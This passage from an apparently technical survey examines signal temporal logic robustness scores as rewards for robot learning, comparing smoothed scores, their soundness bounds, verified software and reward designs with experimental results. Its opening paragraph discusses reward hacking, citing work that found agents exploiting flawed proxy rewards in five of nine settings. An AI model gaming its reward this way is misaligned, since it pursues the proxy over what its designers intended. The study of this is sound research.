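All of these derivations show that the score ranks some policies wrongly, but not how likely training is to arrive at one. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts behaviours with a low proxy return and a high true return, which an agent is unlikely to discover while it improves the proxy. Real training also stops well short of the optimum, and can depart from the incentives in either direction. In the driving simulations of Qian and Mitsch, agents whose safety reward was clipped at zero still kept further below the speed limit than agents trained on the original hand-tuned reward, although the clipped term gave no reward for the extra margin. Some of them also broke the speed limit when the next limit was lower. The closest evidence on how often hacking occurs comes from outside temporal logic. Skalse and colleagues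 cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who built flawed proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

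## Mathematical analysis: nonsmooth scores and their smooth replacements

Some training methods use the gradient of the score, which lists how fast the score changes as each position in the run changes. Minima and maxima make this gradient mostly zero. The line robot with positions 0, 1, 2, 3.5, 4 and 3 scores 1 because of step 4 alone, where it reaches x = 4. Moving that position to 4.1 would raise the score to 1.1, but shifting any other position by 0.1 would leave it at 1. The gradient is therefore 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0.

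The gradient also jumps. If the robot goes further at step 3, the slope for that step stays at 0 until the position passes 4 and step 3 becomes the furthest point. The slope then switches to 1, and the slope for step 4 drops to 0. If the robot goes further at step 4 instead, the slope for that step is 1 up to x = 4.5 and −1 beyond it, because the limit of 6 becomes the tighter requirement. The gradient doesn't exist at these switching points, which makes the score nonsmooth.

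A robot changes its position only through its actions. If each action is a displacement, the position at step 4 is the sum of the first four displacements, so its slope is 1 with respect to each of those and 0 with respect to the fifth. The gradient reaches every action before the critical moment, but it reflects only their effect on that moment.

### Which methods need the gradient

In trajectory optimisation, a solver starts with a sequence of actions, predicts the trajectory with a model of the robot, and changes the actions in the direction that raises the score. Training through a differentiable simulator instead changes the parameters of a policy's neural network, using the chain rule to compute the gradient back through every simulated state. Kinks in the score cause trouble for both methods. For example, a solver that moves the line robot's furthest point in steps of 0.2 goes from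 4.4 to 4.6, where the slope has the opposite sign, then back to 4.4, and never settles on 4.5.

A solver can avoid gradients with mixed-integer programming, which adds a yes/no variable for every predicate at every time step. With linear dynamics and linear predicates, this finds the best trajectory exactly, but the computing time grows exponentially with the number of predicates and time steps (Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin, 2020, *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*). Researchers turned to smoothing because gradient methods scale much better, even though these methods may stop at a local optimum.

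Ordinary policy-gradient learning doesn't differentiate the score. It runs a policy π that chooses actions at random with certain probabilities, and estimates how the average score ρ changes with the policy's parameters from

∇E[ρ] = E[ρ · Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)].

The gradients on the right are those of the policy's probabilities. The score only multiplies them, so its kinks don't matter, and the environment can be a black box. The average score is usually smooth anyway. If the line robot aims for 4.5 and misses by a random amount, the average score has a rounded top where the score of a single run has a sharp peak. Q-learning, which Aksaray and colleagues used, doesn't need the score's gradient either.

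Masking still affects these learners, because improvements away from the worst moment do not raise the score. Smoothing may help by giving some credit for the other moments, but this benefit is separate from differentiability and requires separate evidence.

### Log-sum-exp

The most common replacement for the maximum of m values is the log-sum-exp function, which Pant, Abbas and Mangharam first used for STL in 2017:

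smax(z₁, …, zₘ) = (1/β) · log(e^(βz₁) + … + e^(βzₘ))

The smooth minimum is −smax(−z₁, …, −zₘ). The sharpness β sets how closely smax follows the true maximum. The slope of smax with respect to zᵢ is e^(βzᵢ) divided by the sum of all the exponentials. These slopes are positive and add up to 1, so one can read them as weights.

For the line robot, the margins of x ≥ 3 are −3, −2, −1, 0.5, 1 and 0. With β = 2, their smooth maximum is 1.21, while the exact maximum is 1. Step 4 has 66% of the weight, step 3 has 24%, step 5 has 9%, and the first three steps share the remaining 1%, so a solver receives some information about every step.

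The smooth maximum is never below the true one and exceeds it by at most log(m)/β. The gap reaches this bound when all the values are equal, and it can then make a violation look like a success. Suppose the line robot has 100 steps to reach x ≥ 3 but stops at 2.95 and waits there. If all 100 margins are −0.05 and β is 10, the smooth maximum is −0.05 + log(100)/10, or about +0.41, even though the robot never reaches the goal.

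The smoothed score is correctly negative here only if β is above 92, but an approximation that sharp loses most of the smoothing. At β = 92, a margin 0.1 below the largest gets about one ten-thousandth of the largest margin's weight, so the gradient again depends almost entirely on one moment.

The errors come from the maxima in this case, because the log-sum-exp minimum is never above the true minimum. Gilpin and colleagues therefore keep it and replace the maximum by a weighted mean:

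smax(z₁, …, zₘ) = Σ zᵢe^(βzᵢ) / Σ e^(βzᵢ)

A mean can't exceed its largest input. For example, the mean of 100 values of −0.05 is −0.05. To get a sound score for a whole formula, Gilpin and colleagues first rewrite the formula so that "not" applies only to single predicates. Otherwise the change of sign would turn a safe underestimate into an overestimate.

Welikala, Lin and Antsaklis (2023), in *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic*, compare all four ways of combining these functions.

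| Smooth minimum | Smooth maximum | Positive score proves satisfaction | Negative score proves violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp | Log-sum-exp | No | No |
| Log-sum-exp | Weighted mean | Yes | No |
| Weighted mean | Log-sum-exp | No | Yes |
| Weighted mean | Weighted mean | No | No |

The third combination suits falsification, where a negative score should mean the search has found a real violation. It is unsafe for training an agent to satisfy a formula, because the score can be positive even when a clause fails. At β = 1, for example, two clauses with margins of −0.1 and 0.5 have a weighted-mean minimum of +0.11. Welikala and colleagues also give rules for adding up the errors of nested operators, so a designer can choose β for a whole formula.

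### Means of margins

A drawback of the weighted mean is that it can fall when a margin improves. With β = 2, the line robot's six margins of x ≥ 3 have a weighted mean of 0.761. If the robot ends at 3.2 instead of 3, its last margin rises from 0 to 0.2, but the weighted mean falls to 0.754. The last margin is still well below the mean, and raising it also increases its weight, which lowers the mean by more than the higher value raises it. This does not affect soundness, but a solver that follows this gradient would move the final position away from the goal.

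Smoothing also changes which behaviour scores best. "Eventually" requires only one visit, which earns the full exact score. Under log-sum-exp, having three equally good moments instead of one raises the score by up to log(3)/β, which is 0.55 at β = 2. With the weighted mean, every moment spent far from the goal can lower the score. In a path-planning example from Gilpin and colleagues, a robot trained at low sharpness hurried to each target and stayed as long as it could. They welcome this because a longer stay protects against disturbances, but the formula doesn't require it, and it wastes time if the robot has other work to do. At high sharpness, the same method found a path through a narrow tunnel, which it could have missed with a more conservative score.

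Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, make this kind of averaging the purpose of the score. They want it to reflect how often and how well the requirements hold, over all clauses and all moments. They scale margins to lie between −1 and 1 and define the score of "and" in two cases:

- if every margin is positive, the m-th root of (1 + z₁)(1 + z₂)…(1 + zₘ), minus 1;
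- otherwise, the sum of the negative margins divided by m.

"Always" uses the same rule over time, and "or" and "eventually" use its mirror image. The score for an "and" is positive only if every part is positive, so its sign is always correct. But its size no longer bounds the disturbance that a run can tolerate. For example, margins of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of 0.35, although the smallest margin is 0.1.

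The score is also discontinuous where a clause begins to hold. If the other two margins stay at 0.5 and the first rises through 0, the score jumps from 0 to 0.31. Mehdipour and colleagues acknowledge that the score is not smooth at these boundaries, which a solver has to cross to satisfy the formula.

Experiments on the arithmetic-geometric mean score have produced conflicting results. Gilpin and colleagues used a gradient-based solver to plan 11-step paths for a simulated wheeled robot from random starting points, at least 20 times with each kind of smoothing. The final paths had an average exact score of 0.174 with their own combination, −0.120 with log-sum-exp and −5.467 with the arithmetic-geometric mean. They suspect that the arithmetic-geometric mean's jumps and many local optima trapped the solver, though the tests of that score also used a different software package.

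Ahmad (2026), in *Quantitative temporal logic for safe and robust planning, learning, and control*, obtained the opposite result with a planner that grows a tree of candidate paths from random samples. The planner never found a path that satisfied a visit-then-avoid task when the ordinary score guided the tree, but it did when the arithmetic-geometric mean was used instead. Such a planner tries many directions at once, so it depends less on a smooth slope at any one point. Averaging may help it identify promising partial paths, which a reinforcement learner also needs to do, but neither experiment trained a policy.

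### Why no score has every desirable property

Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that no score for "and" can be sound, idempotent and smooth everywhere at once. A score is sound here if it is at or above zero exactly when the formula holds. It is idempotent if clauses with equal margins receive that margin as their joint score, so "A and A" scores the same as "A".

The proof needs only two clauses. When one has margin 0 and the other has any positive margin, the pair is on the boundary of satisfaction, so a sound and continuous score must be 0. The score is therefore 0 along both positive axes, and both of its slopes at (0, 0) are 0. If the score is smooth, it must then grow more slowly than ε when both margins rise from 0 to a small ε, but idempotence requires it to equal ε.

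Neither the true minimum nor any replacement for it is at once smooth, idempotent (equal margins return their shared value) and sound (the score is positive only if every clause holds). The true minimum isn't smooth, and the arithmetic-geometric mean isn't even continuous. The weighted mean is smooth and idempotent, but when it replaces the minimum, the score can be positive even though a clause fails. The log-sum-exp minimum with sharpness β is smooth, but for two equal margins it returns a score log(2)/β below their shared value, so a run that barely satisfies the formula can get a negative score.

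Varnai and Dimarogonas wanted a score for learners that explore at random, so they relaxed smoothness only at points where several clauses tie for the minimum. They kept soundness and idempotence and added their shadow-lifting property, which rewards an improvement in any one of several equal clauses. They also required that the score lie between the smallest and largest margin and that doubling all margins double it. Their formula for a violated "and", with smallest margin z₋ and a parameter ν, is

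Σ z₋e^(rᵢ)e^(νrᵢ) / Σ e^(νrᵢ), where rᵢ = (zᵢ − z₋)/z₋.

These properties mean that improving one clause can lower the score. If two clauses both have a margin of −1, the score is −1, and a small improvement in one of them must raise it. But Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that the score must return to −1 as that clause's margin grows without limit and the other stays at −1, so the score has to fall at some point. With ν = 3, it starts falling before the improving clause is satisfied. The score rises from −1 to −0.93 as that clause's margin goes from −1 to −0.5, then drops to −0.97 as the margin reaches 0.

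The score was tested on a simulated robot that had to visit two small circular regions, each at least once every four seconds. It had to achieve a score of at least 0.05 with little effort. The learning algorithm tried random variations of the robot's control signal and moved towards those with lower objective values, so it never differentiated the score. In some runs, a hand-designed controller also guided the robot towards the regions. The table gives the share of the 25 runs in each condition that found a feasible solution.

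| Score for "and" | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Among successful runs, those using the new score reached satisfaction 20 to 25% sooner than those using the minimum. Without guidance, however, 15 runs succeeded with the new score and 21 with the minimum. Chance could explain that gap with so few runs, but the result doesn't support the idea that a learner needs a smoothed score to succeed. Varnai and Dimarogonas suggest that the arithmetic-geometric mean did badly because it rewards partial progress too generously. It often steered the robot towards a visiting pattern it was too slow to complete. They tried only one task, and the learner adjusted a control signal for a single starting point, so the results may not carry over to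 neural-network policies.

### Sparsemax

Log-sum-exp becomes sound if one subtracts its largest possible error, log(m)/β, from every maximum. The robot that waits at 2.95 then scores −0.05, as it should. Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026), in *SparseMax-∂STL*, argue that soundness isn't enough, because the gradient must also point at the violation. They set two requirements:

- The smoothed score must never exceed the exact score, and must lie below it by at most an amount that the designer can calculate before optimisation.
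- If a few critical samples are worse than all the others by some gap, their combined weight must stay above a fixed positive number however many harmless samples the run contains.

To meet both, they replace each maximum by an operator based on sparsemax, a function from machine learning. For a smoothing parameter γ, sparsemax gives the value zᵢ the weight

wᵢ = max(zᵢ − θ, 0)/γ,

with the threshold θ chosen so that the weights add up to 1. Every value at or below θ has a weight of exactly zero. The smooth maximum is Σ wᵢzᵢ − (γ/2)Σ wᵢ² + γ/(2m). For a minimum, the weights come from the values with their signs reversed, and the result is Σ wᵢzᵢ + (γ/2)Σ wᵢ² − γ/2.

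With γ = 1 and the line robot's margins for x ≥ 3, the threshold is 0.25. Step 4 has weight 0.75, step 3 has weight 0.25, and the other four steps have none. The smooth maximum is 0.65, which is below the true value of 1.

Damera and colleagues prove that each smooth operator is at most (γ/2)(1 − 1/m) below the exact minimum or maximum, which is less than γ/2 for any number of samples m. They extend this to whole formulas by adding the operators' error bounds along each path from the full formula down to a predicate and taking the largest sum. This works because exact minima and maxima don't enlarge the errors of their inputs. In the line robot's formula, "and" joins two clauses and each temporal operator covers six moments. With γ = 0.3, the error is at most 0.075 for "and" and 0.125 for each temporal operator, so the smoothed score is at most 0.2 below the exact one.

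Such a bound also limits how far smoothing can distort the choice of policy. If one policy's exact average score is more than 0.2 above another's, its smoothed average is higher too. The arithmetic-geometric mean has no comparable guarantee, because its distance from the exact score depends on the margins.

Sound log-sum-exp fails the second requirement. Suppose k violating samples lie a gap Δ below N harmless ones in an "always" clause. Under log-sum-exp, the violating samples have a combined weight of k/(k + N·e^(−βΔ)). Each harmless sample has little weight, but thousands of them together can have most of it. Even if β is raised as the run gets longer to hold the worst-case error at ε, the weight on the violating samples tends to zero whenever Δ is less than ε. Under sparsemax, their weight is at least min(1, kΔ/γ), whatever the length of the run. Log-sum-exp would also work with a small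 enough ε, but choosing one requires knowing Δ, which depends on the trajectory and isn't known in advance.

Damera and colleagues tested this on a simulated seven-joint arm that shares a table with a person. The arm must stay out of the person's reach zone until it has picked up a part. In four starting trajectories, its tip overshoots into the zone for about a third of a second and then waits just outside. As the horizon grows from 10 to 80 seconds, the wait grows from 287 to 3,787 samples, while the violation covers 18 or 19 samples and the exact score stays at −0.05.

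The comparison covered five smoothed scores, including two versions of generalised-mean robustness, a later form of the arithmetic-geometric mean. For d clauses joined by "and", with margins zᵢ, generalised-mean robustness is the power mean (Σ zᵢᵖ/d)^(1/p) if all margins are positive, with the geometric mean at p = 0. If any margin is zero or negative, it is −(Σ |min(zᵢ, 0)|^q/d)^(1/q). Large negative p and large positive q bring it close to the exact minimum. In a second test, a solver repaired similar trajectories for 16 pick-up and handover locations. The last two columns of the table give the solver's median results for a 40-second horizon, also from a starting score of −0.05.

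| Smoothed score | Value at 10 s | Weight on violation, 10 s | Weight on violation, 80 s | Updates until first satisfied | Exact score after 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp | +0.023 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 6 | 0.001 |
| Sound log-sum-exp | −0.177 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 17 | 0.097 |
| Generalised mean, p = 0, q = 1 | −0.0006 | 0.024 | 0.002 | 5 | 0.003 |
| Generalised mean, p = −10, q = 10 | −0.029 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.014 |
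| Sparsemax | −0.220 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.172 |

Plain log-sum-exp gives a violating trajectory a positive score because of the "until" in the formula, whose score is a maximum over possible pick-up moments. An early intrusion into the zone gives all of these moments the same negative score, and log-sum-exp overestimates a maximum most when the values tie. Under sound log-sum-exp, the number of updates before the first satisfying trajectory grew from 4.5 at a 10-second horizon to 17 at 40 seconds, while under sparsemax it stayed at 1.

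The generalised mean with large exponents was as fast as sparsemax, but sparsemax leaves a larger margin. The solver minimised effort subject to a score of at least zero, which under the generalised mean allows the arm to stop right at the boundary. Sparsemax underestimates the exact score, so the same constraint keeps the arm away from the boundary.

In a test with a simulated wheeled robot, the solver had to keep every smoothed score at or above zero. Under plain log-sum-exp, which is unsound, it still returned a path that cut 0.058 metres into a forbidden disc. Sound log-sum-exp kept the robot 0.045 metres outside the disc, and sparsemax kept it 0.087 metres outside. When Damera and colleagues required a margin of 0.2 metres, only these two scores achieved it, with 1% and 4% more effort, respectively, than plain log-sum-exp.

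Sparsemax also has drawbacks. Its actual error on the arm's trajectories was 0.17, against 0.13 for sound log-sum-exp, so it rejects more runs that narrowly satisfy the formula. In 3 of 32 optimisations at 40 seconds, the solver never met its smoothed constraint. Samples beyond the threshold have zero weight, so the gradient doesn't reflect how close any of them is to becoming critical. The guarantees also apply only to the sampled moments, so a robot that clips an obstacle between two samples can still have a positive score.

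Sparsemax reduces the number of updates only with first-order solvers, which use only the gradient. *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, uses sparsemax in a solver that also uses exact second derivatives. In a task with two arms and 200 time steps, the solver needed three updates with either sparsemax or sound log-sum-exp. Sparsemax was still 18 times faster, and up to 27 times faster in the other tests, because its many zero weights leave far fewer derivatives to calculate. At 400 time steps, the zero weights reduced the number of products needed for the second derivatives from 1,204 to 63.

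Both papers optimise single trajectories with a known model. The weight result should matter for a policy trained through a differentiable simulator, because that training uses the same gradient over long runs. It has little bearing on ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent receives only the value of the score. There, sparsemax's downward error changes the reward without giving the agent a gradient in return.

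### Verified and faster software

Formulas for smoothed scores are easy to get wrong in code, particularly for nested temporal operators. In *GradSTL*, Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) address this with Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They define a smoothed score and its derivative in Isabelle, prove properties of both, and have Isabelle generate the code that a neural network's training software calls. The definitions cover all of STL, including "until", and allow unevenly spaced samples.

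GradSTL has a machine-checked proof that its derivative is correct at every positive level of smoothing, so a learner follows the slope of the function that the code computes. Its soundness theorem is weaker because it applies only in the limit as smoothing goes to zero. GradSTL joins values two at a time with log-sum-exp, which gives the same result as joining them all at once. A hundred margins of −0.05 at a sharpness of 10 therefore have a smooth maximum of +0.41, and the machine-checked proofs do not rule out this wrong sign.

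The theorems also do not constrain the size of the score. The printed rule for "always" puts the time since the window opened into the same minima and maxima as the margins. Without smoothing, a robot that is 2 metres over a limit half a second into the window, and within the limit at all other times, scores −0.5 instead of −2. The sign is right, but the score mixes seconds with metres, which brings back the problem of units in a new form.

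Chevallier and colleagues demonstrate the software on one path for a medical robot that must fetch medicine, take it to a patient and return to its dock within 50 seconds. They start with straight lines that run through the furniture and sample the path at 50 unevenly spaced times. After 500 gradient steps, the path satisfies the formula. This is a useful check that the pieces work together, but it doesn't involve a policy or a comparison with another score.

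*STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025) aims to compute robustness scores faster. An earlier library, STLCG, worked backwards through a trajectory one step at a time. STLCG++ copies the trajectory into a grid, masks the entries outside each time window, and takes all the minima or maxima at once, which suits graphics processors. On six formulas and trajectories of up to 512 steps, it cut computing time on graphics processors by about 95% in one programming framework and 85% in another. The "until" operator needs a three-dimensional grid, so its memory use grows with the cube of the trajectory's length. On an ordinary processor, one version of STLCG++ took about nine times as long as STLCG for this operator.

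The order of calculation can also change a smoothed score. Log-sum-exp gives the same result whether a program combines three values at once or combines two and then adds the third, but the weighted mean does not. When STLCG applied the weighted mean step by step, it repeatedly softened values from early in the calculation, which distorted the score and reduced those values' share of the gradient. STLCG++ avoids this by taking each mean in one operation. "Until" is harder because it mixes minima and maxima. *ScanSTL* (2026), a newer parallel evaluator, splits the exact "until" into blocks that it can process separately, but this method fails when smooth functions replace the exact ones.

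STLCG++ can also differentiate the score with respect to the time windows in the formula, so a solver can adjust the requirement along with the trajectory. In one example, the robot had to stay in a target region for a window that initially covered 68% of the run, and the solver shortened the window to 47%. The designers intended this trade-off and added a term that favours longer windows, but a positive score shows only that the robot satisfied the solver's final formula.

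A fast and correct gradient doesn't ensure that a trajectory will satisfy the formula either. Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues used the score to guide a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into a trajectory through many small corrections. At each correction, the gradient of the score nudged the trajectory towards satisfying a formula. The final trajectories satisfied one formula in 52% of cases and another in 62.5%. The paper gives no rate for the unguided model, so it is unclear how much the gradient helped.

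## Simulation experiments: ways to turn a formula into a reward

One requirement from the experiments of Bozkurt and colleagues shows what an agent has to remember when its score depends on the whole run. An agent controls a signal x, such as the position of a cart. Whenever x goes above 3 or below −3, the agent must bring it back to the centre, between −2 and 2, within 30 steps:

always (if x > 3 or x < −3, then eventually{0–30} (−2 < x < 2))

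Suppose two carts are both at x = 2.5 and moving at the same speed. One first passed x = 3 five steps ago and has plenty of time. The other first passed it 29 steps ago and will violate the formula unless it reaches the centre on the next step. A policy that receives only position and speed has to treat the two carts alike. The reward has the same problem, because arriving at x = 1.9 satisfies the formula after 30 steps but violates it after 31.

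Many algorithms learn a single value for each state, which relies on the Markov property, meaning the current state and action are enough to predict what follows. Without it, the value learned for x = 2.5 is an average over carts with plenty of time left and carts with none. Bozkurt and colleagues warn that this can destabilise learning or even make it diverge, particularly in methods such as Q-learning that rely on these values.

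Each return to the centre meets the deadlines of all earlier visits, so the only missing information is the number of steps since the oldest visit not yet followed by a return. A counter of those steps is enough to tell whether the run can still satisfy the formula. But a different formula needs a different memory, and the agent also needs a reward it can learn from before the run ends.

### Storing recent states

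Aksaray and colleagues used a window of recent states. With it, the agent would receive about 30 past positions and the current one, enough to tell the two carts apart. Their method covers formulas with up to two layers of temporal operators, such as an "eventually" inside an "always".

However, a robot on a line that can move left, move right or stay has 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion, possible 30-step histories from each starting point, while the counter has about 30 values. A neural network doesn't need a table entry for every history, but it has to learn which stored positions matter, and its input grows with the formula's time window.

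### Fixing the timetable in advance

If the designer decides beforehand when everything should happen, the agent needs only a clock. Saxena, Sandeep and Jagtap (2022), in *Funnel-based Reward Shaping for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a floor that rises over time. They take the part of the formula inside the temporal operator, compute its margin ρ(sₜ) in the current state, and pay the agent the difference between that margin and the floor:

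reward at time t = ρ(sₜ) − L(t), where L(t) = ρₘₐₓ − (γ₀ − γ₁)e^(−lt) − γ₁

Here ρₘₐₓ is the largest possible margin. The constant γ₀ makes the floor start at the smallest possible margin, and γ₁ sets the level it eventually approaches. The rate l makes the floor reach zero at a chosen time t\*. For "always{a–b}", t\* is a, the start of the window. For "eventually{a–b}", the designer can pick any time from a to b.

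Suppose the line robot must be between 3 and 6 at some point within five steps. Its margin is −3 at the start and at most 1.5. With t\* = 5 and γ₁ = 0.5, the floor at steps 0 to 5 is −3, −2.03, −1.30, −0.74, −0.32 and 0. A robot with positions 0, 1, 2, 3.5, 4 and 3 then gets rewards of 0, 0.03, 0.30, 1.24, 1.32 and 0. A faster robot could also satisfy the formula by waiting at 0 and jumping to 3 on the last step, but its rewards would be negative while it waited.

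The funnel therefore adds a preference for steady progress that the formula doesn't contain. If t\* comes before the end of the window, the floor keeps rising above zero, so "eventually" becomes closer to "get there by t\* and stay". Because the agent maximises the sum of its rewards, a large margin at one time can also make up for a violation at another. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee.

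In one task, a pendulum must balance upright from step 400 to step 700, then hold still horizontally on one side from step 1,000 to 1,200 and on the other from step 1,700 to 2,000. Each window has its own funnel, and the agent moves from one funnel to the next. When windows overlap, the agent gets the smallest of their rewards. The printed margin uses the smaller of the angle and speed errors where the formula requires the larger, so a pendulum at rest would get the highest margin at any angle.

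Funnels can't express the return requirement because its deadline depends on when the agent visits a target instead of being fixed in advance.

Jagabathula and colleagues, working at the same institute, replaced the funnel around the margin with a tube around the state itself. Before training, a separate program finds a moving region such that any run that stays inside it satisfies the formula. The tube can be a ball with centre c(t) and radius r(t), or a box with a lower and an upper limit for each state variable. The rewards are

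ball: k(r(t) − distance from c(t))

box: Σ kᵢ min(xᵢ − lowerᵢ(t), upperᵢ(t) − xᵢ)

The method can cover the whole of STL because the tube already contains all of the formula's timing and logic. If the formula allows a spacecraft to pass through either of two regions, the tube fixes which one. For the return requirement, it would fix in advance when the agent visits each target and when it comes back. The tube does not adjust this schedule if a gust of wind delays the agent.

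The box reward also brings back weights, since the designer sets each gain kᵢ. Because the reward adds the terms together, the agent can earn a positive total while one variable is outside its limits. For example, with gains of 1, a cart that is 0.4 metres inside its position limits and 0.1 radians outside its angle limits earns 0.3.

Jagabathula and colleagues demonstrate the method on a wheeled robot, a cart-pole and a spacecraft. The cart starts with its pole hanging down and must swing it to within 15° of upright by 5 seconds and keep it there. The cart must also stay between positions 4 and 5 from 10 to 12 seconds, and between −4 and −3 from 18 to 20 seconds. Finding the tube took about 25 seconds, and training took about 15 minutes. The cart briefly left the tube between 10 and 12 seconds and then recovered. For the spacecraft, an existing controller followed the tube without training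 but exceeded the actuator limit, while the trained policy stayed within it. These are single demonstrations without satisfaction rates, repeated training runs or trained baselines, so they show that the method can work but not how reliably.

### Searching for a timetable

*TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) breaks a formula into regions to reach, regions to stay in and regions to avoid, and represents each unspecified moment by a time variable. For "eventually{0–160} in A, and eventually{0–160} in B", one choice of times is step 35 for reaching A and step 120 for reaching B. Once the times are fixed, the task is a series of ordinary goals.

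A single policy learns to follow many timetables. Its inputs are the timetable, a clock, its progress through the goals and flags for broken "avoid" clauses. The method chooses training timetables by random search, favouring those with high future reward as predicted by its critic network. It still picks some timetables purely at random, because an untrained critic's predictions are unreliable. On a simple simulated robot, agents succeeded 80% of the time when all training timetables were random and 54% when all came from the critic-guided search. Success rose to 89% with a mixture of random timetables, critic-guided timetables and timetables reused from the best earlier runs.

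Meng and colleagues tested the methods on five simulated systems: a point moving in a plane, a wheeled robot, a seven-joint arm, a quadrotor and a four-legged "ant". For each system, they wrote ten formulas and trained every method with seven random seeds. The baselines included a method with stored states in the style of Aksaray and colleagues, a recurrent network, and a method that replaces stored states with flags for parts of the formula. Each baseline had ten attempts from every starting state, and only the highest-scoring one counted, while the new method had a single attempt.

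On the moving point, stored states reached a success rate of 84.11%, close to the new method's 87.53%. The difference was much larger on harder systems. The new method succeeded 86.46% of the time on the quadrotor and 61.57% on the ant, where most of the baselines stayed below 10%. Longer tasks also worsened the performance of stored states, flags and the recurrent network, even on the moving point. Two other baselines still performed well when the horizon grew to 1,000 steps. Both adjust the whole policy to raise the scores of complete runs rather than learning a value for each state, so they don't depend on the Markov property in the same way.

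The most useful result comes from an ablation in which Meng and colleagues removed parts of the memory or the reward and retrained on all ten formulas for the moving point.

| Memory besides the current state | Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clock and flags | Final score only | 11.73% |
| Clock and flags | Final score, penalty for broken "avoid" clauses | 46.85% |
| Clock and flags | As above, plus a bonus for each goal reached | 49.80% |
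| Clock and flags | Final score, penalty, margin of the current goal | 84.59% |
| Clock only | Final score, penalty, margin of the current goal | 47.51% |
| None | Final score, penalty, margin of the current goal | 11.43% |
| Full method | All terms | 88.99% |

Agents need both a good memory and a good reward, because an agent with a good memory and only the final score did about as badly as one with a good reward and no memory. The low figure for the final score suggests that a single reward at the end of the run gives the agent too little to learn from. Scores can still train an agent, since the stored-state baseline also learns from them and did well on the same system. Among the positive rewards, the margin of the current goal, given at every step, made by far the largest difference.

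The full reward also has four hand-set weights: 20 for progress, 20 for success, 0.5 for the current margin, and 1.5 to 3.5 for the penalty for broken clauses, depending on the system. The method doesn't handle "or" or formulas with "eventually" inside "always". The return requirement would need a separate time variable for every step at which the agent might have to return, and the experiments used at most five time variables.

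### A new scoring rule

The score can also remain the reward if its minima and maxima change. Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, start from the fact that the minimum of two numbers is half of their sum minus half of the gap between them. For n margins with largest gap δ, they define the score of "and" as

(Σ zᵢ − δ · erf(μδ)) / n

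Erf rises smoothly from 0 towards 1, so the rule subtracts almost nothing from the mean when the margins are similar and more when they differ. With μ = 0.3, margins of 1, 1 and 3 score 1.26 and margins of 1, 1 and 1.5 score 1.14, while the ordinary minimum is 1 in both cases. The implementation uses a smooth approximation of the gap.

The rule is not sound, since margins of −0.5, 1 and 1 score +0.26 although one clause fails. Singh and Saha argue that this doesn't matter for a reward, because a learner can move towards good behaviour whatever the sign of the score. Improving one margin can also lower the score. If margins of 1, 1 and 3 become 1, 1 and 4, the score drops from 1.26 to 1.20, because the penalty for the wider gap outweighs the gain in the mean.

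The experiments tested the rule on six simulated robots that had to move forward without falling. A typical formula for the one-legged hopper is "eventually{0–15} speed above 0.5, and always{0–20} height above 0.7 and tilt below 1". At every step, the agent receives the score of the most recent window. This score depends on earlier states, but the policy has no added memory of them. The method avoids most of this problem without solving it, because the windows last at most a few dozen steps and a robot's current speed and posture reveal a lot about its recent past.

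The table compares policies trained on the exact score with policies trained on the new rule. The competing smoothed scores were log-sum-exp, the arithmetic-geometric mean and the score of Varnai and Dimarogonas. The last two columns give the exact score, averaged over the time steps of the test runs.

| Robot | Distance, exact score | Distance, best rival | Distance, new rule | Average exact score, exact score | Average exact score, new rule |
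|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 308 | 471 | 542 | 7.30 | 12.04 |
| Hopper | 12.1 | 14.0 | 17.3 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Ant | 35.0 | 40.0 | 85.0 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Walker | 8.6 | −0.1 | 18.7 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Swimmer | −1.6 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Humanoid | 6.7 | 18.4 | 26.8 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

The new rule produced the fastest robots every time, and nearly all of their test runs were safe. But it had a clear advantage on the exact score only for HalfCheetah, the one robot whose formula has no safety clause. Masking explains the pattern. If a hopper's height margin is 0.52, moving faster than 1.02 doesn't raise its exact score, because height is then the smallest margin. The new rule still rewards the extra speed, which helps if the designer wants the robot to run as fast as possible, but the formula only required a speed of 0.5.

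The comparison is also less certain than the spread of the test runs suggests. Each figure comes from testing a trained policy with 100 different seeds, so the spread doesn't include variation between training runs. In a later table in the same paper, HalfCheetah's distance under the new rule is 416 after the same number of training steps, below the best rival's 471. Singh and Saha also tuned their own rule's parameters on these robots but took the rivals' parameters from earlier papers.

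### Reward machines with STL events

A reward machine's current state records the agent's progress through the task. If the agent receives that state as an input, the rewards satisfy the Markov property again, as long as the events that trigger the machine's transitions don't depend on a longer history.

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues write the machine by hand and use STL formulas as its events. A formula's final score isn't yet available during a run, so a monitor computes a lower and an upper bound on it. For "eventually{0–30} in the centre", the best margin so far is a lower bound. A designer can trigger an event when the lower bound passes a threshold, which means success is already certain, or when the upper bound drops below a threshold, which rules success out. Most of the event formulas cover ten steps or fewer, and the agent can receive their current scores as extra inputs. The researchers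 use longer formulas mainly to evaluate complete runs, because the partial score of a long formula carries little information about the final result.

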